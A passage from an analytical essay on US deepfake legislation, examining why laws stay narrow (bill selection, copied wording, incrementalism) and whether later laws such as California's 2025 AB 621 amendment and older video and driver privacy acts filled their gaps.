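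The drafting record also contains little evidence that legislators usually checked whether existing laws were enough. Utah's lawmakers did consider their consumer-protection statutes when they dealt with AI. But California's legislators passed their 2019 bill despite the news publishers' argument that existing tools were enough. Carver later concluded that none of the first four states to regulate election deepfakes had made proper use of counterspeech, the practice of answering a lie with the truth. Older laws also barely cover the bikini pictures, which is another reason to doubt that legislators usually checked.

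### Broad bills that fail

Even if no legislator thinks narrowly, laws can end up narrow because broad bills fail more often. Suppose legislators introduce 100 broad bills and 100 narrow ones on the same subject, and 5 of the broad ones and 20 of the narrow ones pass. Four in five of the resulting laws are then narrow, although half the bills were broad. Someone who studies only enacted laws would miss this effect.

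The University of Denver's CAID makes this argument about deepfakes, reporting that bills pass if they define the harm narrowly and borrow from existing law, while bills that need new regulatory systems tend to stall. It also reports that disclosure rules for election deepfakes have had a steadier record than outright bans. The conclusion is plausible, but CAID gives no passage rates for bills on elections, intimate images or general synthetic media. It instead groups bills by words in their titles, with passage rates of about 8% for bills that prohibit or require something and 7% for bills with unclear titles. CAID also states that the DEFIANCE Act became law in 2024, although only the Senate had passed it, so its other summaries need checking too.

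A bigger problem is that CAID's general category includes rules on watermarking, commercial impersonation and singers' rights over their voices. These are separate subjects, not broader versions of a ban on fake nudes. A fair test would compare broad and narrow bills on the same subject.

None of the attempts to widen Texas's 2019 law has succeeded, and all four broad bills in Public Citizen's table on intimate deepfakes failed. Congress has passed the narrow TAKE IT DOWN Act but not the broader NO FAKES Act.

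However, broad bills can also win nearly unanimous support. Tennessee's ELVIS Act passed with no votes against it, and only one Minnesota legislator opposed the state's ban on nudification tools. Breadth seems to hurt a bill mainly when it puts costs on groups that can organize against it, as Colorado's law did to employers and lenders. The music industry supported the ELVIS Act, and film studios got an exemption.

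A vivid case might also narrow the law by influencing which bills pass, without changing the wording of any bill. A committee that has just heard from a schoolgirl may pass the bill that would have helped her and let a wider one lapse. This effect would be hard to distinguish from ordinary caution about broad bills unless narrow bills did noticeably better after the case than before it.

### Copied wording

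Legislators usually build on existing laws. CAID describes a familiar template for state laws on intimate images, in which legislators identify a victim, define the act, attach a penalty and refer to the criminal code. The intent requirement in Wisconsin's 2025 law matches Virginia's, which dates from a statute on real photographs. Someone who shares a fake nude for amusement can avoid liability under Wisconsin's law because of a choice Virginia's legislators made before they had considered deepfakes.

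Election laws have shared phrases too. California's AB 2839 and Hawaii's Act 191 both refer to harm to a candidate's "reputation or electoral prospects", and Michigan's 2023 law, which came before the robocall, contains nearly the same idea. California's legislators cited the robocall in their findings, but the wording that limited the law was probably already in circulation, so the event a sponsor cites need not be the source of a law's text.

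Copying also makes the number of laws weaker evidence. If most of the 31 states with election-deepfake laws borrowed from a few originals, their laws aren't 31 separate tests of what legislators do after a scandal, because one early drafter's narrow choice could appear in a dozen states. That drafter may have had a vivid case in mind, and copying would then spread that case's influence to states that never experienced it.

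Organized interests also supply wording for bills, as the record companies did in Tennessee and Congress, and legislators' fear of being faked themselves may have strengthened the focus on candidates. California and Hawaii both treated broadcasters and websites more leniently than ordinary speakers, possibly to reduce opposition and possibly because federal law protects websites from liability and forbids stations to censor candidates' own ads. These exemptions made the laws harder to defend in court, where both judges counted the unequal treatment of speakers against them.

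### The case for small steps

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that narrow policy changes are often sensible, because nobody can work out all the consequences of a sweeping law in advance or get everyone to agree on the values behind it. He thought officials do better to compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, try one, and correct it when they see the results. People can agree on such a step even when they disagree about the theory behind it.

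Deepfakes fit this argument. The technology has changed quickly, and a law based on how fakes were made in 2019 would already look dated. Legislators who disagree about AI and free speech can agree that nobody should post fake nudes of a classmate. Other states have been able to learn from California and Hawaii without defending a broad law of their own.

The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955). Oklahoma had barred opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription but exempted sellers of ready-made glasses. Opticians argued that this was unequal treatment, but the Court upheld the law, saying that reform may go "one step at a time" and may address the part of a problem "which seems most acute to the legislative mind". Under that standard a legislature doesn't have to explain why something seems acute, so it may simply be responding to a front-page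 story. But the standard is much more lenient than strict scrutiny, and it doesn't apply to laws that restrict speech because of its content.

*Lee Optical* also concerned people who wanted to escape a law. A deepfake victim whom the law doesn't cover wants it to reach further, and courts will almost never extend a criminal law to help her. Because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, each step that Congress takes helps only later victims. If it banned degrading bikini fakes tomorrow, prosecutors couldn't use the ban against the people who made them in January 2026.

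Correcting mistakes as they appear works better for harms that grow slowly. Software can do a lot of harm while legislators wait. Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to an estimate cited by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Many state legislatures meet for only a few months a year.

Lindblom expected organized groups to watch over the interests that each small step neglected. The groups involved in deepfake legislation protected their own interests well. Film studios got their exemption in Tennessee, platforms got lower damages in the NO FAKES Act, and record companies got the right to sue. A woman whose colleagues pass around a fake picture of her drunk has no trade association to represent her, so she depends on advocacy groups with many other priorities, or on the next vivid case being enough like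 hers. The defense of small steps is therefore weaker for rules that protect individuals, as most deepfake laws are meant to do, than for rules that affect well-organized industries.

### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Comparing the US with England and Wales is one way to test the effect of the First Amendment, since people in both places use the same image tools and read about the same scandals, but Parliament doesn't have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Mai and colleagues found that American law covers less. England and Wales ban making an intimate image of an adult without consent and supplying tools intended for that purpose, while US federal law bans neither. England and Wales also ban possessing training materials for making child abuse images.

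The comparison with Britain supports the free-speech explanation, with some reservations. Michigan bans making sexual deepfakes and Minnesota tried to ban the tools, so the First Amendment hasn't stopped American legislators from passing such laws, whatever the courts eventually decide. Parliament also left gaps, such as possession of fake nudes of adults and guides to making them. And a British government with a majority can usually pass its bills, so fewer broad ones fail, which makes it hard to separate the effect of free-speech law from that of selection.

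Because the robocall has an exact date, a researcher could check whether U.S. election-deepfake bills changed after it. The sample would be every bill introduced between early 2023 and October 2, 2024, when Mendez first blocked AB 2839. Including failed bills would remove the effect of selection, and counting each family of copied bills once, at its earliest version, would deal with copying. Free-speech doctrine on deepfakes hardly changed in that period, so it couldn't explain a sudden shift.

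The test would be whether election bills written after January 21, 2024 were more likely to copy the robocall's particular features, by mentioning phone calls, covering sound, or addressing lies meant to keep people from voting. Sexual-deepfake bills from the same legislatures would be a useful comparison, because drafters may have been adding sound anyway as voice cloning improved. If the election bills changed and the sexual-deepfake bills didn't, the robocall would be the most likely reason.

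The FCC's ruling of February 8 complicates the picture because it put AI voices under the existing restrictions on robocalls less than three weeks after the call. Legislators who knew about the ruling had less reason to write a law about phone calls. If phone-call bills increased anyway, that would be strong evidence that the vivid case influenced them. If they didn't, either the robocall had little influence on wording or legislators had noticed that an older law now covered such calls, and only the hearing records could show which.

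## Whether later laws fill the gaps

Gaps in a law matter less if legislators soon close them. Premise 5 is that they usually don't. Most deepfake laws date from 2024 or later, which is too recent to test this, but two older American privacy laws also followed widely reported cases, and legislators have had decades to amend them.

### Judge Bork's videotapes

In 1987, while the Senate was considering Judge Robert Bork for the Supreme Court, a Washington newspaper obtained a list of his household's video rentals and published an article about them. Congress responded with the Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988. The act bars a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing that a customer requested or obtained particular videos, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary of a pending case, *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026). Companies need the customer's informed, written consent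 for such disclosures, and a violation can cost them $2,500, according to law.co.il's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Hear an Appeal* (2026).

The act protects all customers, famous or not, but only one kind of record. A bookshop that gives a reporter a list of someone's purchases doesn't violate it, though the harm is much the same and customers could enforce a similar rule for bookshops just as easily by suing. The act's sponsors had noticed part of this gap, and their bill originally covered library records. A Senate committee dropped those records because it couldn't settle how law enforcement would get access to them, not because of anything in Bork's case.

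States filled some of the gap. Michigan's 1988 law covers books and sound recordings as well as videos, and nearly every state protects library records. Congress has not added any of these categories to the federal act. The act's one significant amendment, signed in January 2013, loosened the rules by letting companies get consent online, once, for up to two years. Netflix wanted customers to be able to share their viewing on Facebook.

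Courts have done more than Congress to keep the Video Privacy Protection Act current. It covers video cassettes and "similar audio visual materials", and in 2012 a federal judge ruled that this phrase includes Hulu's streaming service. But in 2025 a federal appeals court held that the act doesn't cover cinema tickets, because a cinema doesn't rent, sell or deliver the film to its customers. Texas's ban on deepfake videos has no phrase like "similar audio visual materials" that courts could apply to newer technology.

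Many recent lawsuits are about tracking pixels, code that tells another company what a visitor does on a web page. Michael Salazar signed up for a newsletter from 247Sports, a college sports site owned by Paramount, and watched videos there that contained a Facebook pixel, according to Balls and Strikes' *The Supreme Court’s Right Flank Wants to Give You Fewer Privacy Rights* (2026). A federal appeals court ruled that he was not a "consumer" under the act because a newsletter is not video, Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Takes Up Key VPPA “Consumer” Question* (2026) reports. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., agrees, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026), while those in New York and Chicago have sided with newsletter subscribers.

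Paramount argues that a broad reading would turn the act into an "unworkable internet-privacy regime", according to Law360's *Paramount Urges High Court To Limit Video Privacy Lawsuits*. EPIC's *MediaPost* (2026), a digest of press coverage, quotes privacy groups replying that the act protects anyone with "a commercial relationship" with a video provider. Both sides can cite the Bork case, which led to the law. Bork was a paying video customer, which supports Paramount's position, but the harm was that strangers learned what he watched, which is also Salazar's complaint.

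The Supreme Court heard the case on October 14, 2026. In *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, Ford (2026) thought the Court would probably side with Salazar, though several justices signaled that they might rein in such lawsuits. Balls and Strikes was more pessimistic about the conservative justices. Even if Salazar wins, pixel lawsuits will face another obstacle in some states. The New York appeals court ruled in 2025 that a disclosure counts only if an ordinary person could use it to identify who watched the video, and few people can read a pixel's code.

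### Rebecca Schaeffer's address

In 1989 an obsessed fan shot the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at the door of her Los Angeles apartment. He had paid a private investigator, who got her address from the state's motor vehicle records. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 bars state motor vehicle departments from releasing drivers' names, addresses, photographs and other personal details except for 14 listed uses. Drivers can sue anyone who knowingly obtains or uses the information for any other purpose.

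One of the 14 exceptions lets licensed private investigators get records for any of the other permitted uses. Stalking is not a permitted use, so the request that led to Schaeffer's death would now be illegal. But the protection depends on the investigator finding out why the client wants the records and being honest with the department. Laws rarely include an exception for the profession involved in the case that prompted them.

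Congress strengthened the act after five years. Several states had agreed to sell license photographs to a private company, which caused a public outcry in 1999. Until then, states could release drivers' details for marketing unless the driver objected. Congress required states to get the driver's express consent first, and set stricter rules for photographs, Social Security numbers and medical information.

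Courts have mostly read the act broadly. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in *Reno v. Condon* (2000), and in *Maracich v. Spears* (2013) it ruled that lawyers couldn't use the exception for litigation to find new clients. In 2023 a federal judge let drivers sue Meta over a pixel on the website of California's motor vehicle department. But the information has to come from the department. In 2019 an appeals court ruled against a man whose details a car dealer had taken from his license, because he had supplied the license himself.

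The act's largest gap is therefore in the sources it covers. A stalker today can find an address in property records or buy it from a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal information. In 2020 a gunman who had found federal judge Esther Salas's home address killed her son, Daniel Anderl, there. That year New Jersey passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers have their home addresses removed from websites. A federal law for judges followed in 2022.

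These laws fill the gap for people like the new victim's family, but not for an actress with a stalker. California's version, signed in 2026, requires data brokers to delete the details of elected state officials and judges within 10 days of a request, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026). Other Californians are protected by the state's general privacy laws, which were not prompted by a murder. They can use the same deletion platform but have to wait longer, because brokers only have to check it every 30 days.

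### From 18 states to 36

Ballotpedia's counts seem to show deepfake laws widening much faster, but its earlier counts make the apparent doubling between January and July 2026 very unlikely. *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* reported in January that 18 states covered both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults. Ryan (2026), in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*, put the number at 36 by July.

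| Date | States with a sexual-deepfake law | Covering both kinds | Covering only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 29 | 12 | 17 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 33 | 12 |
| September 2025 | 46 | 18 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 18 | 28 |
| July 2026 | 48 | 36 | 12 |

The figure of 18 could be right only if 15 states had repealed part of their laws in the two months after July 2025. More likely, someone wrote the sentence around the end of 2024, when Ballotpedia counted 32 states with sexual-deepfake laws, and later editors updated the total but not the 18. Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* contained the same sentence in September 2025.

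The real increase between July 2025 and July 2026 was therefore about three states. Wisconsin is probably one of them, since it extended protection to adults in October 2025. That leaves about two for 2026. The other 15 or so states in the apparent rise already covered both kinds by mid-2025.

States did close gaps quickly before then. The table's first row comes from *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker* (Yanora, 2024). Over the next 13 months, 21 more states began covering both kinds, but only 16 states passed their first sexual-deepfake law. So at least five states that had covered only one kind added the other, which counts against premise 5. But 12 states still covered only one kind a year later, though some of them may have older statutes that the tracker leaves out.

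The periods when election laws apply have not widened in the same way. In June 2024, 10 of the 17 states with such laws limited them to a period around an election. By July 2025, 18 of 28 did, a slightly larger share, according to Ballotpedia.

### California's sexual-deepfake law since 2019

California's 2019 law let victims sue people who made and published sexual deepfakes of them. In 2024, one state bill made it a crime to create and distribute sexual deepfakes of adults, and another required social media companies to provide a way to report them, according to Pluribus News. The governor signed two more bills that September on AI-generated sexual images of minors (Nguyễn, 2024, *California governor signs 2 bills to protect children*).

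The 2019 law changed most in October 2025. The table compares the law before and after that amendment, using the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) for the old text and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) for the new.

| Element | 2019 law | After the 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Audiovisual works | Any visual work, including a single image |
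| People | Anyone who seems to give a performance they didn't give | Anyone portrayed; a minor's consent is no defense if the defendant should have known their age |
| Content | Nudity or sexual conduct | Same |
| Acts | Publishing a fake, whether or not the publisher made it | Adds running a "nudify" service, and knowingly or recklessly helping others break the law |
| Knowledge, if someone else made the fake | Must know there was no consent | Enough that the publisher should have known |
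| Remedy | Victims can sue for set damages of up to $30,000, or $150,000 for malice | Up to $50,000, or $250,000 for malice; prosecutors can also sue |

The old wording, with its terms "performance" and "audiovisual work", fits actors better than schoolgirls, and even the amended law lets a "talent agent" approve a consent agreement. Williams was optimistic in thinking that the old law would help the woman with the doctored Instagram picture, because a single picture is not obviously an audiovisual work. Legislators took six years to remove the doubt, although they meet every year.

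The Senate committee's analysis mentions the Taylor Swift images and school cases, and the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, cited five students expelled from a Beverly Hills middle school for making fake nudes of classmates. These cases may explain why the bill added still images and minors, but not why it covers companies that keep nudify sites running, such as hosting firms. Once such a company receives evidence of what a site does, it has 30 days to stop serving the site, or a court will presume that it is helping to break the law.

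That rule came from the experience of David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, who sued some of the largest nudify sites in August 2024 and later sponsored the bill. He told the committee that existing law let him sue the sites but not the companies that enabled them, and that the penalties were too small to deter anyone. TechNet, a technology industry group, won clearer rules on notice and on which services count, but still opposed the enforcement provisions. The Assembly had already passed the bill 78 to 0.

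Like the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the law still leaves out bikini pictures and may not cover a fake sent to one friend. It defines a nudify service as one whose "primary purpose" is making sexual images, which leaves out general chatbots such as Grok. The governor signed the amendment less than three months before the Grok scandal.

A 2026 law on digital replicas may help with some of these harms. It extends California's right of publicity to realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness and brings some uses of them under the state's impersonation laws, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. It is doubtful that a degrading picture counts as impersonation if it isn't presented as coming from its victim.

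California's 2019 election law covered the 60 days before an election, and in 2022 legislators only postponed its expiry from 2023 to 2027. AB 2839, the broader 2024 law, covered 120 days before an election and, in some cases, 60 days after, until Judge Mendez blocked it. The state then turned to general rules on AI content, Axios reports. Its AI Transparency Act, which partly took effect in August 2026, requires AI-generated images to carry disclosures. An amendment signed soon afterward extended the act to smaller AI services but shifted its focus from visible disclosures to ones embedded in the content. Voters watching a fake video will not see an embedded disclosure unless the site detects it and displays a warning.

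### What one law does to the next

Passing a law can make the next one easier, because legislators have a text to amend and prosecutors and victims' groups have a reason to ask for improvements. But it can also reduce the pressure to act, because legislators can say they have dealt with the problem. Few people will propose amendments if that pressure has gone, so when several are proposed and all fail, the cause is more likely to be opposition or a crowded legislative calendar.

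California's sexual-deepfake law is the best evidence that one law helps the next. The 2025 amendment rewrote the section of the civil code that the 2019 law had created, and its supporters included groups that would use it, such as police chiefs, district attorneys and consumer lawyers. The template that CAID found in state laws on intimate images also helps later laws. National totals support this too. States passed 52 deepfake laws by early July 2024, and they have kept up that pace since, even though nearly every state now has one.

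Election laws have attracted fewer attempts at revision. By early 2025, 20 states had restricted election deepfakes, but only Mississippi, New Hampshire, New York and Texas had bills to revisit those laws, according to R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025). Passing the laws may have relieved the pressure to legislate. However, 16 states had acted only the year before, and legislators may have wanted to see how their laws worked. Enforcement would have shown them, but Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, called the laws "largely symbolic" and found no apparent prosecutions in the most recent elections. Without cases, nobody is in Chiu's position of losing an argument because of a gap in the law.

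Passing a narrow law did not relieve the pressure for a broader one in Texas or Congress. Texas legislators have tried repeatedly to widen the state's 2019 election law and failed, and congressional sponsors kept promoting the broader NO FAKES Act after the TAKE IT DOWN Act passed.

The older privacy laws give mixed evidence. Congress improved the driver privacy law within five years, but only after a new controversy, and laws covering addresses from other sources came only after another killing. The video privacy law better fits the idea that passing a narrow law relieves pressure for further legislation. Library records were dropped from that bill, which was sure to get attention, and Congress never returned to them. However, state library laws may have made a federal one seem unnecessary.

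A law can also give companies a reason to want it weakened. The video law offers $2,500 for each violation, which attracted class actions, and the companies facing them have a strong interest in narrower rules. Something similar happened in California, where people used an old wiretapping statute to sue over web tracking. In 2026 legislators limited one kind of these lawsuits, including some already in court. Deepfake laws that let victims sue platforms or software companies for large fixed sums could provoke a similar response, while a law that only punishes individuals, such as a classmate or a former boyfriend, gives no industry a reason to lobby against it.
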